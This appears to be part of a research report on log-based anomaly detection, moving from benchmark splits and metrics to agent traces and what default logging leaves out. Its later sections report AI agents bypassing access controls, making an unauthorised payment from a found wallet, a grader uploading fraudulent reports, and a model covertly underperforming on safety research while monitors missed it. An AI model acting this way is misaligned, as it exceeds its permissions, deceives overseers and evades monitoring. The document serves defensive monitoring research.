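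New normal lines probably explain the gap between the low scores on BGL and the near-perfect result of the simple template list. In Wittkopp's counts, the first fifth of BGL contains 1,541 distinct normal lines after masking, and the rest of the log adds 47,267. A detector that has seen only the first fifth has little basis for telling a harmless new line from a new alert.

Wittkopp and colleagues suspect that attribute anomalies which aren't also template anomalies are among the hardest to detect, but they couldn't check because the two types overlap so heavily in all three logs. This gap matters most for agents, because an agent that deletes `/srv/prod-db` instead of `/tmp/build` produces this type of anomaly. The supercomputer logs have too few examples to measure how often a detector would miss it.

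Ali and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared NeuralLog on raw text and on templates. Raw text improved F1 by less than 0.01 on BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird, by 0.03 on HDFS and by 0.35 on Hades. Part of the gain may come from avoiding parsing errors. According to Wu and colleagues, NeuralLog also removes numbers from the raw text, including values such as amounts. The large gain on Hades is based on a test set with only about 28 anomalous windows. The tiny gains on the supercomputer logs would be expected if their anomalies already have their own templates. They don't show that a detector can ignore values in a log where the value itself is the anomaly.

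Ali and colleagues left out the OpenStack logs, another public dataset, partly because only four of its 2,069 sequences contain anomalies, which is too few for a useful test. They also cite a 98.5% overlap between its normal and anomalous template sequences, so templates alone can hardly separate them. If researchers generally drop datasets in which normal and anomalous sequences look the same, the remaining benchmarks will make template-based detectors look better than they are.

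High scores on the usual benchmarks are therefore good evidence that counts can reveal anomalies that have their own templates or change the usual number of messages. The scores show almost nothing about how much discarding parameter values hurts detection. When the templates alone reveal nearly every labelled anomaly, a detector that discards all values can score the same as one that uses them perfectly.

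### Failures and alerts, but no misuse

The labels also limit the benchmarks, because the anomalies in the following datasets are all malfunctions, and none involves a person or program using working software for a harmful purpose. *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026) explains that in Thunderbird and BGL, a hyphen in the first column marks a line as a non-alert, and any other entry marks an alert. The creators of the Hadoop dataset shut down machines, cut network connections and filled up hard disks. The F-dataset's creators injected 16 types of error into OpenStack's programming interfaces, and Hades contains faults injected into Spark.

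Suppose someone had logged in to Thunderbird with a stolen password and copied another user's files. A successful login is a routine event, so the line recording it would probably carry a hyphen, the label for non-alert messages. If a detector flagged the login because it came from an unusual address, the benchmark would count a false alarm, and the detector would score lower than one that did not use the address.

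Labels on single lines create a related problem. Wu and colleagues observe that these labels tie each anomaly to a particular event or its parameters and leave out causal links between events. When an agent pays money into an account named in a stranger's e-mail, each log line may be harmless on its own, so an evaluator has to label the whole run. Wu and colleagues call for new datasets with other types of anomaly.

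Some public datasets do contain attacks. ADFA-LD, a dataset from the Australian Defence Force Academy for testing intrusion detectors, records the requests that programs make to an operating system. According to Ali and colleagues, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger recommend it because its anomalies are harder to detect than those in HDFS, Hadoop, BGL and Thunderbird. However, the public version replaces every request with a number and contains no message text or parameter values. Researchers can use it to test whether the count and order of events reveal an attack, but not whether a file name or an address would have revealed it sooner.

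## How data splits and metrics change the scores

A published score depends on the detector and the anomalies in the log, but also on which sessions researchers train on, which they test on and how they summarise the results. On HDFS and BGL, a different choice of test sessions can make a nearly perfect detector look poor.

### Why repetition makes a random split easy

In a *random split*, chance decides whether a session goes into the training set or the test set. If a test session has the same count vector as a training session, a supervised detector only needs to remember the label. Suppose that a vector occurs $k$ times in a log and 70% of the sessions go into training. The chance that a test session with this vector has no match in the training set is about

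$$0.3^{\,k-1}$$

If a count vector occurs five times in a dataset, the chance that a random split puts all five copies in the test set is less than 1%. Vectors in HDFS occur almost 1,000 times on average. In one random split of HDFS, Xiao and colleagues found that 99.95% of test sessions matched a training count vector, as did 88.39% of test windows in BGL. Detectors that read templates in order also benefit, because 98.09% of HDFS sessions and 72.96% of BGL windows share their full template sequence with at least one other.

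A lookup table that stored the usual label of each training vector could therefore classify nearly all HDFS test sessions, but it could not classify a new kind of session.

Two other splits are harder. A *chronological split* trains on the earlier part of a log and tests on the later part, as an operator has to. A *group-disjoint split* puts each group of related sessions, such as those with the same count vector, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

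*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) points out that shuffling puts near-copies of test windows in the training set, and that data change over time. Grouping by count vector keeps sessions with identical vectors on the same side of the split, but still mixes early and late sessions. A chronological split tests whether a detector copes with change, but some later sessions may still repeat earlier ones.

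### Six detectors under stricter splits

Xiao and colleagues compared these splits using six supervised detectors with fixed settings. Three used count vectors, two used template embeddings, and one, an LSTM, read the templates in order. The random and chronological splits used 70% of the data for training, including a part reserved for choosing alarm thresholds. The group-disjoint split aimed for the same proportions. The table gives average precision, averaged over five runs:

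| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, group-disjoint | BGL, random | BGL, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Template sequence, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
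| Embeddings, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Ten of the twelve scores under random splits are above 0.98. Under the stricter splits, every detector does worse and the ranking changes. On HDFS, counts with logistic regression ranks fifth under the random split but first under the group-disjoint one. On BGL, embeddings with XGBoost leads clearly under the chronological split, although two count detectors beat it under the random split.

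Logistic regression may have done well on HDFS because it adds up the contributions of individual templates. A template that usually signals a failure therefore raises the anomaly score even in a combination that never occurred in training. But its lead is uncertain. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.103 for logistic regression and 0.227 for the random forest, and Xiao and colleagues ran no significance tests.

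The group-disjoint test sets probably never included the most common normal count vector, because more than half of the normal HDFS sessions share it and no test set contained more than 31% of all sessions. A detector in daily use would mostly process familiar sessions like these, so the group-disjoint scores may understate its average performance. They are more useful for judging how it handles a kind of session that nobody has labelled yet.

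### New templates in the later part of BGL

New templates explain much of the drop on BGL. In the chronological split, 1,222 of the 2,746 templates appear only in the test period, and 55.5% of the anomalous test windows contain at least one of them. A random split spreads these windows across the training and test sets, so the detector can learn from many of the later templates and their labels.

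If the only alert in a window has a new template, XGBoost with counts effectively receives 99 familiar lines and no alert, because the feature that counts new templates was always zero in training. A model that uses embeddings can still use any familiar words in the new template.

A window can contain both a new template and an alert without the alert itself being new. *FAME* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) avoids this ambiguity by scoring single lines. It uses the first 85% of BGL for setup and the rest for testing, and 79.8% of the anomalous test lines had templates that were absent during setup. A random forest given only template IDs had 99.9% precision but 20.2% recall. That recall matches the share of anomalous lines with familiar templates, which suggests that the forest found nearly all of those and almost none of the others.

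FAME sorts lines by type of failure and passes many of them to small language models that read the text. It detected 97.7% of the anomalies with new templates. On Thunderbird, however, the random forest with template IDs was already perfect. A chronological split therefore doesn't make a benchmark hard if the later anomalies have the same templates as the earlier ones.

### Other periods and parser settings

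A single chronological split tests only one stretch of a log. Xiao and colleagues therefore also trained on the first 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of BGL and tested each time on the next 10%:

| Test period | Anomalous windows | Counts, XGBoost | Embeddings, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 1.3% | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 60–70% | 10.8% | 0.376 | 0.663 |
| 70–80% | 13.2% | 0.588 | 0.760 |
| 80–90% | 5.9% | 0.332 | 0.776 |

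Counts scored higher than embeddings in the first period, with an average precision of 0.902 against 0.838. This period had the fewest anomalies, which normally lowers average precision, so its anomalies must have been much easier to rank. The amount of training data, the mix of events and the number of known templates all differ between periods, so the table can't show which of these mattered most. A researcher who tested only the first period would have concluded that counts work well on later data and that embeddings are unnecessary.

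Parser settings had a smaller effect. Xiao and colleagues tested their own version of Drain at three similarity thresholds, along with Drain3, a widely used implementation. On the 70/30 chronological split, XGBoost scored between 0.617 and 0.741 with embeddings and between 0.432 and 0.460 with counts. Embeddings did best at the lowest threshold, which merges the most messages, but their scores also varied considerably between runs with the same parser. With Drain3, the standard deviation was 0.177, more than the 0.124 difference between the highest and lowest scores across parsers.

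### What earlier and later studies found

In 2022, Le and Zhang's *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* warned about random splits after comparing them with chronological splits on BGL, using one-hour windows and 80% of the data for training. DeepLog's F1 fell from 0.927 with the random split to 0.426 with the chronological one. It still found almost all the anomalies, but the share of normal windows it flagged rose from 1% to 56%, because it treats every new template as an anomaly. New templates can therefore cause false alarms in one detector and missed anomalies in another.

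The supervised detectors in that study lost much less. LogRobust's F1 fell from 0.981 to 0.967, and a convolutional neural network's fell from 0.978 to 0.908. Le and Zhang concluded that the split mainly affects detectors trained without labelled anomalies. This conclusion needs revising in light of the results of Xiao and colleagues, whose six detectors were all supervised and all did much worse under the chronological split.

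The length of the windows may explain part of the difference. A one-hour window of BGL contains about 1,300 lines on average, so an anomalous window has more chances to include a familiar alert than a shorter one would. When Le and Zhang used windows of 100 lines under a chronological split, LogRobust's F1 was only 0.810. They also reported F1 scores above 0.99 for all five detectors when they grouped BGL lines into sessions by machine, and suggested that these sessions preserve useful links between events. But that test used a random split, so repeated sessions may account for some of the improvement.

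Later studies mostly confirm that random splits inflate scores, though the amount varies. Sedláček (2025), in *Srovnání metod pro detekci anomálií v log datech*, a thesis on HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird, found lower and more variable scores on data kept in sequence than on shuffled data. Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo (2026), in *LogCDM*, describe a detector whose F1 fell from 0.984 to 0.930 on HDFS and from 0.965 to 0.870 on BGL. For HDFS, they ordered the blocks by first timestamp, whereas Xiao and colleagues had judged that the released sessions lacked a reliable order.

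LogCDM still performed fairly well on BGL partly because it learned from labelled anomalies. It combines a network that predicts the next template with two measures of how events follow one another, and uses labelled sessions to learn how to weigh them. Without that supervised stage, the prediction network alone had an F1 of 0.390 on the chronological split. An operator with no labelled harmful sessions would have to rely on something closer to the prediction network alone.

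The main exception is a study by Nyyssölä and colleagues, in which shuffling did not improve the results of four unsupervised detectors. The detectors' mean AUROC was 0.625 on chronological data and 0.617 on shuffled data. Unsupervised detectors can't memorise the labels of repeated sessions, so they benefit less from copies in the training set. They can still benefit from having later templates in the training set, as DeepLog did.

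Nyyssölä and colleagues trained on 5% of most logs instead of 80%, and they suspect this explains their disagreement with Le and Zhang. Many of the logs also have a burst of new templates near the start, which makes an early sample unusually informative. In their own tests, some detectors did much better on the Liberty log after shuffling, so the result doesn't show that shuffling is harmless for every unsupervised detector.

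### Ten harmful sessions in a million

A realistic split doesn't make a benchmark's precision realistic, because harmful sessions may be far rarer in deployment than anomalies are in the benchmark. Suppose that a company runs a million agent sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.25%. On an average day, it flags

$$0.9\times 10=9$$

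harmful sessions and

$$0.0025\times 999{,}990\approx 2{,}500$$

harmless ones. Precision is 9/2,509, or about 0.36%, so reviewers have to read about 279 flagged sessions for every harmful one they find.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions is harmful, the detector's recall is $r$ and its false-positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The same recall and false-positive rate give very different results at the anomaly rates of the two benchmarks:

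| Sessions | Share anomalous or harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL windows | 10.11% | 0.976 | 0.936 |
| HDFS sessions | 2.93% | 0.916 | 0.908 |
| Agent sessions in the example | 0.001% | 0.004 | 0.007 |

A detector could score an F1 above 0.9 on both benchmarks and still overwhelm the company's reviewers with false alarms. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to be nearly 280 times lower, at about nine in a million.

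A false-positive rate of 0.25% is not unusually high for a log detector. FAME's precision and recall on BGL imply that it flagged about 0.13% of normal lines, even though it had more than 50,000 labelled lines for setup. FAME's rate is per line, so its rate per session would be higher.

Le and Zhang tested the effect of rare anomalies by removing sessions from the benchmarks. When they reduced the share of anomalies in HDFS from 15% to 0.1%, LogRobust's F1 fell from 0.982 to 0.513. Its precision was only 0.519, although it flagged just 0.1% of the normal sessions. LogRobust also had fewer anomalies to learn from, which may explain part of the drop.

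They recommend reporting *specificity*, the share of normal sessions that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. This helps when anomalies are common. On a random split of Spirit, DeepLog had an F1 of 0.929 but a specificity of 0.386, so it flagged 61% of the normal windows. But specificity can mislead when anomalies are very rare. The detector in the agent example has a specificity of 99.75% and still raises 2,500 false alarms a day.

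### How much reviewers can read

The work those alarms create depends on how long each one takes to check. Wang and colleagues describe a production system in which engineers have to read about 300 lines and spend around 2.5 hours on each falsely flagged window. At that rate, 2,500 false alarms a day would take 6,250 hours to check, or about 780 people working eight hours each. Agent sessions may be quicker to review, but few companies could check them all by hand.

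A more useful measure is therefore recall at a fixed review budget. If reviewers can read $B$ sessions, they take the $B$ highest-scoring ones:

$$\text{recall at } B=\frac{\text{harmful sessions among the top } B}{\text{all harmful sessions}}$$

Suppose the company's reviewers can read 100 sessions a day. If the detector gives only a yes-or-no verdict and they choose at random among its 2,509 alarms, they find 0.36 harmful sessions a day on average. The review limit therefore lowers recall from 90% to 3.6%. A detector that ranks the sessions well could help them find many more harmful sessions in the same 100 reviews.

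AUROC doesn't measure how many harmful sessions reviewers would find if they checked only the highest-ranked ones. For example, two detectors could each rank a million sessions, ten of them harmful. The first puts five harmful sessions in the top 100 and the other five around place 100,000. The second puts all ten around place 50,000. Both have an AUROC of about 0.95, because on average about 5% of the harmless sessions rank above a harmful one. But reviewers who check the top 100 sessions would find five harmful ones using the first detector and none using the second.

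AUROC can also make a large change look small. When Talukdar and colleagues switched from a random to a chronological split of BGL, AUROC fell only from 0.995 to 0.970, but the share of anomalous-normal pairs ranked in the wrong order rose sixfold, from 0.5% to 3%. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.975 to 0.900. On Thunderbird, where only about 1% of windows are anomalous, LogCDM had the same AUROC of 0.970, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.825.

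F1 has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a threshold that may be unrelated to the number of available reviewers. In the chronological BGL test by Xiao and colleagues, logistic regression on counts had a higher F1 than XGBoost on counts (0.423 against 0.396), although XGBoost had much better average precision. A threshold can also make a score too optimistic if researchers set it using the final test data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that this gives the detector information that an operator wouldn't have before deployment.

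Xiao and colleagues did report recall at fixed budgets, but only for detectors trained on one log and tested on the other. This resembles the position of an operator who has no labelled agent sessions and trains on a public log instead. They used embeddings with XGBoost, and in their most generous setting the embeddings could draw on the unlabelled templates of the test log:

| Training log → test log | Recall, 1% budget | Best possible, 1% budget | Recall, 5% budget | Precision, 5% budget |
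|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS → BGL | 4.4% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 31.8% |
| BGL → HDFS | 6.8% | 34% | 22.1% | 12.9% |

The best possible recall is low because the budget covers fewer sessions than there are anomalies. Reading sessions at random would give a recall of 1% or 5%, so the detectors did help. But with a 5% budget, reviewers would still have missed more than three quarters of the anomalies in either log. The results also varied widely between runs. A company with a million agent sessions a day would have to read 50,000 a day on a 5% budget.

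## What agent logs record and where unsafe behaviour shows in them

AI agent software usually writes structured records instead of lines of text, so a log parser has little to do. However, widely used logging systems leave out tool arguments and messages unless the operator enables them, and many kinds of unsafe behaviour show only in that content.

### The fields of an agent trace

An agent trace usually consists of *spans*. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with a start time, a duration and a set of named fields. Every span except the first also points to a parent, the larger operation it belongs to, so the spans of a run form a tree.

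OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, has names for these spans and fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agent runs. Suppose that a user asks a mail agent to send Bob a report. In a simplified layout, the trace might look like this:

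```
invoke_agent mail-assistant   14:02:07.0  7.5 s  conversation conv_81
    chat model-x              14:02:07.1  2.9 s  tokens in 2140, out 58
    execute_tool find_contact 14:02:10.0  0.2 s
        arguments  {"name": "Bob"}
        result     {"email": "bob@example.com"}
    chat model-x              14:02:10.2  2.6 s  tokens in 2231, out 71
    execute_tool send_email   14:02:12.8  0.5 s
        arguments  {"to": "bob@example.com", "subject": "Q3 report"}
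        result     {"status": "sent"}
    chat model-x              14:02:13.3  1.1 s  tokens in 2320, out 24
```

The trace has six spans with the following fields:

- The *operation* is `invoke_agent` for the whole run, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The indentation shows the parent.
- The *conversation ID* connects spans from the same conversation, so it gives the operator a natural session.
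- Each tool span also holds the *tool name*, the *arguments* and the *result*.
- The *token counts* measure how much text the model read and wrote. The input grows with each call because the program sends the model the chat history again.
- An *error type*, such as `timeout`, appears only if an operation fails.

OpenTelemetry's tool span has no field for permissions, but some products record them. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes a tool span with two child spans, one for the wait for a permission decision and one for the execution. Claude Code also logs each finished call with the source of its approval, such as a person or a configuration setting. If the agent starts a second agent for part of the task, the second agent's spans go under the span of the tool call that started it.

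### Few templates and many values

In a server log, the template usually shows what happened. "Received block `<*>` of size `<*>` from `<*>`" makes sense without the values. The equivalent in an agent trace is `execute_tool run_shell`, which shows only that the agent ran some command.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. Span types, model names and parent-child links have a fixed form because the logging software determines them. User questions, retrieved documents and model messages are mostly free text that depends on the task.

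If each combination of operation and name counts as a template, the mail agent's trace has four templates, which occur 1, 3, 1 and 1 times. An agent with 20 tools would have little more than 20 templates, however varied its work. The detector can read these templates directly from the operation and name fields, so a template parser adds almost nothing. If the trace is first converted to lines of text, a parser such as Drain may even merge different tools into one template.

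At least one product already exports something very close to a count vector. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, lists a metric that counts tool calls by tool name and by success or failure. OpenAI says the tool field holds an internal name, such as `shell` or `apply_patch`, not the command or patch itself. Listing a folder and deleting a database from the command line would therefore each add one to the `shell` count.

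One advantage of counts for monitoring agents is that they ignore harmless changes of order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent may call the orthopaedics tool before or after the psychiatry tool. A detector that reads sequences has to learn that both orders are normal, but the count vector is the same for both.

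### What research logging systems capture

In their survey, Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to agent logging by where each observes an agent, what it records and how it obtains the data. Most record individual model and tool calls and link each call to its run. Inputs, outputs, timing and cost are also common. AgentTrace, one of the systems in the survey, stores the arguments and return value of each function it observes.

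Fewer approaches record *reasoning*, meaning text in which the model plans or explains its actions, and similarly few record *permissions*, meaning what the agent was allowed to do. Wang and colleagues explain that software can observe a tool call directly, but the model's reasoning is available only if the model or its developer exposes it. A recorded permission helps only if someone has linked it to the action it covers.

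The same call can be authorised in one run and unauthorised in another, so a detector cannot reliably tell which it is if the log records the call but not the permission. Some systems try to fill gaps in the log afterwards. Watson, for example, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that this reasoning is inferred, so it is weaker evidence than an explanation recorded from the agent itself.

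Most approaches put the logging code inside the agent's software, where it has the most context. Others log from outside, at the point where the agent's requests reach a tool or the operating system. External logging can record actions that the internal code misses, but those actions must be matched to the agent and task that caused them. Only a few approaches combine the two. Records of messages between agents are patchy, so an operator may have a detailed trace of each agent without being able to follow a request from one to the next.

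### What the default settings leave out

The research systems in the survey commonly keep inputs and results, but the default settings an operator gets are more restrictive. The table shows what remains once the operator turns on exporting, which is off by default in both Codex and Claude Code's tracing.

| Field | OpenTelemetry conventions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Recommended | Yes | Yes, in the metrics |
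| Tool arguments | Only on request | Size only | Not among the listed fields |
| Tool results | Only on request | Size only | A snippet |
| User's prompt | Only on request | Length only | Length only |
| Token use | Recommended | Yes | Yes |
| Source of approval | No field | Yes | Yes |

In its *Generative AI semantic conventions*, OpenTelemetry tells developers of logging software not to record instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, and makes recording tool arguments and results optional. A notice in that document says the conventions have since moved to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, still describes capturing content as opt-in under the current conventions.

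With these defaults, the parameter values are gone before any parser or feature extractor runs. The mail agent's trace would lose every line that contains arguments or results, so sending the report to Bob would look the same as sending it to a stranger, apart from small differences in timing and token use. Except for those differences, a detector that reads the full log would have no more information than one that counts templates.

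Logs can also omit a tool's name. In Claude Code's records of model requests, a tool from a server that the user configured appears only as "custom" unless the operator asks for details. If an agent starts using a second such tool, an operator can't tell from those records that it is new. The records of finished tool calls have their own name field.

Claude Code has separate settings for including prompts, tool details and tool content in its logs. Even with tool details on, it shortens argument values of more than 512 characters and limits the arguments of each call to about 4,000 characters in total, so the log may hold only part of a long e-mail. Its record of the model's response also leaves out the model's thinking. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session, but Anthropic warns that the format is internal and changes between versions, so any update could break a monitoring program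 that depends on it.

OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for recording less, including the cost of storing large texts, legal requirements, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. Logs can also expose private data, as happened in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The requests contained one user's access key and the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and they ended up in a log that anyone could read.

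For systems in production, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and recording only a reference to it in the span. A detector that needs the arguments would then have to read both stores. OpenAI keeps more than the Codex defaults when it monitors its own use. In *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a proposed change to the Codex code, owenlin0 (2026) explains that the company's internal security logs intentionally include tool calls, arguments and outputs because they are useful there.

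Operators who can't change the agent's own logging may still be able to collect tool-call arguments elsewhere. Liu and colleagues record the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, because confidentiality often prevents an operator from seeing an agent's prompts or reasoning.

### Five places where a signal can sit

Once an operator knows which fields a log contains, the next step is to ask which of them would change if the agent did something unsafe. There are five possibilities:

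| Where the signal is | Example with the mail agent | Does it change the count vector? | Is it in the default records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new event, or an unusual number of events | It calls a tool that exports the whole address book | Yes | Usually |
| An argument | It sends the report to a stranger | No | No |
| The order or combination of calls | It sends the report before the approval it should wait for | Not if only the order changes | Tool order, but not the values that connect calls |
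| The wording of a text | It tells the client that a late payment has arrived | No | No |
| Nothing unusual in the log | It writes a worse report than it could | No | No |

The same action can leave signals in several places. Which log the operator reads also matters, because an action that looks ordinary in the agent's trace may stand out in the log of the website or database it affects.

Public accounts of real incidents seldom describe the underlying logs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that the public material on an incident is often too limited to interpret easily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends what incident reports should include and which records developers should keep for investigators. The agents' actions in the cases below come from the public record, but the log fields that would have revealed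 them are inferences, except where OpenAI has quoted the model's reasoning.

### New events and unusual numbers

The clearest example of unsafe behaviour that counting log entries would detect comes from DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Counting edits per day in the wiki's own log would have revealed the increase.

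The agents' own traces may have been less clear. If the agents used a general tool for web requests, each post would have looked like any other request, with the wiki's address among the arguments. Nolan (2026) describes the agents as a swarm, and if many of them shared the work, each session may have had a fairly normal number of requests. The operator would then have had to count requests to each website across all sessions, which requires the address. A count vector for a single session contains neither the address nor the total across sessions.

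Similarly, the number of Vanderbilt requests would have been enough to show that something was wrong, but only their text showed that the agents were looking for crime data.

An attempt to get past a barrier can also leave its own events in the log. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published a list of 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a government website blocked a request from an internal model, and the model then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission.

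A blocked request would probably appear as a failed tool call, which adds to a count if failures have their own template. The download may also have produced an unusually large result. By default, Claude Code records the type of error and the size of the result in bytes, so a similar log could have contained both signs of trouble without any of the content. Neither sign is conclusive, because agents often run into blocked pages during ordinary research and many legitimate downloads are large. A count vector would also miss the size of the result, because it records only that a call returned.

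### Arguments

In many incidents, the agent used an ordinary tool with a harmful value. For example, AgentRisk (2026), a small online catalogue of incidents and a weak source, lists an agent that sent $250,000 instead of $4 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Only the amount would differ from the intended payment, so a limit on amounts would catch this case if the log includes the amount.

The Prisma and PocketOS database deletions have the same structure. The decisive field was the text of the command in the Prisma case and the identifier of the storage volume in the PocketOS case. The identifier mattered because the volume belonged to a production system. That fact may not have been in the log, in which case the operator would have needed a separate list of production volumes to recognise the danger.

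The permissions a command runs with can also make it risky. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* repeats several examples from OpenAI. In one, a model started a second coding session with higher permissions than it needed. In another, a model tried a command that could have ended many running processes, but the command timed out.

The timeout would probably have appeared as an error in a default log, although timeouts are common and most are harmless. A reviewer would need the command's text to learn what it would have done. Whether the higher permissions would show by default depends on the product. Codex records its approval settings and those of the *sandbox* (the restricted environment in which commands run) with every event. Claude Code records whether the agent asked to run a particular shell command without the sandbox, but only if the operator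 has turned on tool details.

### Order and combination

Liu and colleagues define a normal run $\mathcal{P}$ of an agent by two conditions:

$$\text{Normal}(\mathcal{P})=\text{Struc}(\mathcal{P})\wedge\text{Sem}(\mathcal{P})$$

$\text{Struc}$ holds if the agent called its tools in an order that fits earlier runs, and $\text{Sem}$ holds if the steps make sense together. In their hospital example, the agent normally looks up symptom keywords and analyses the patient's description before it calls a department's tool. Calling the department's tool first violates $\text{Struc}$, and a detector can identify this from the tool names and their order.

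The agent violates the second condition if it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The order of the calls is the same as for a patient with an earache, so the detector needs the arguments or results as well as the tool names. It has to compare the symptoms in one call with the department in another.

Two documented cases seem to be of this second type. In the first, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorised payment on June 26, 2026, to complete a task during testing. Forlini writes that it used a cryptocurrency wallet it had found in public, which the testers hadn't given it. A payment from a wallet the testers had provided could have looked identical, even in its arguments. The difference is where the wallet's details came from, so a detector would have to find those details in an earlier tool result and check that they were absent from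 the user's instructions.

In the second case, the PocketOS deletion, the agent used a valid access token. Its use was suspicious because the agent had read the token in an unrelated file.

Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbering restarts with each new process, so if a user resumes an old session, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by time first and using the numbers only for events with the same timestamp. A detector that sorts by number alone could report an order violation that never happened.

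### The wording of a text

The best-documented signals in OpenAI's disclosures are in the models' written reasoning. In the hospital case, the model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical before going ahead. In the wallet case, the model questioned whether it had permission to make the payment, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" (OpenAI's report, quoted by Forlini).

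Someone reading those passages would have known to look more closely, but many monitoring systems wouldn't have them. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that relatively few logging approaches record reasoning, and Claude Code's record of the model's responses omits it. Keeping the text also helps later investigation, even if nobody reads it in time to stop the action. OpenAI discovered the wallet payment only in September, almost three months later, but could still quote what the model had written.

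A reader can have the text and still fail to recognise the problem. In the hospital case, OpenAI used another AI model to grade the results of the research task. The grader didn't consistently treat the unauthorised access as a problem and marked some of the responses as correct. Its job was to grade a task, so the case is weak evidence of how well a dedicated monitor would have done with the same text.

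In the most recent of the 19 cases, from October 6, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found in an evaluation. If it normally uploaded reports, the event would have looked routine, and the false statements would have been in the text of the reports. Even that text might have looked normal on its own. To detect a false report, a reviewer has to compare it with the evidence it describes, which may be in a different part of the trace or in another system.

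The text of a tool result can also matter, because it may contain a prompt injection. If the agent ignores the injected instructions, that text is the only record of the attempt. Neither the OpenTelemetry conventions nor Claude Code would keep the text by default.

### Behaviour that leaves no odd event

An agent can behave unsafely by doing a task badly on purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

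An agent that abandons a working solution probably edits files, runs tests and starts again, as it would during honest debugging. Its log need not contain a new tool, a dangerous argument or a step out of order. An open refusal would be easier to find. Claude Code, for example, logs a special event when a model request ends in a refusal, so counting these events would show how often that happens.

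OpenAI measured the problem by comparing matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when it framed the work as research on AI capabilities. It therefore failed about 90% of the items in the first group and 84% in the second. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.90}{0.84}\approx 1.07$$

Failed items were only 1.07 times as common under the safety framing, so one failure is almost no evidence that the model held back. The difference becomes clear only when someone grades the results of many comparable tasks. A count vector contains no grades, and neither does an ordinary agent trace unless the operator adds them. To detect this behaviour, an operator would have to test the quality of the agent's work directly, because even a more detailed log of its actions might look normal.

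## Detection experiments on agent traces

Since late 2025, researchers have tested a range of detectors on agent traces, including some that use only tool names, counts and sizes. Searches of recent preprints found no study that compares a Drain-style parser and its template counts with content features on agent logs. Wang and colleagues describe none of the nine anomaly-detection studies in their survey as a pipeline of this kind. The closest experiments take tool names directly from the trace, which for most agents is almost the same as using parsed templates.

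### Tool names and content on the same sessions

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) comes closest to testing what a detector loses without parameter values. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks, such as managing files or searching the web, with 34 tools. It has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker changes the arguments of a tool call in 7% of the attacks, falsifies the tool's result in 11%, and does both in 82%. A second dataset, ATBench, has 502 benign and 497 attacked sessions, which typically contain only two or three tool calls.

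Zavrak describes each tool call in two ways:

- The *metadata* consist of the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text, so that identical texts get the same number and different texts usually get unrelated ones.
- The *content* consists of two *content embeddings*. MiniLM turns the first 512 characters of the arguments into 384 numbers, and does the same for the response.

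The metadata resemble a count vector. If a session has three calls to `list_files` and one to `send_email`, its count vector holds a 3 and a 1. Averaging the tool names over the four calls gives 0.75 and 0.25, the same counts divided by their total. Zavrak's neural networks combine the calls in roughly this way and also take the maximum, which records whether a tool occurred.

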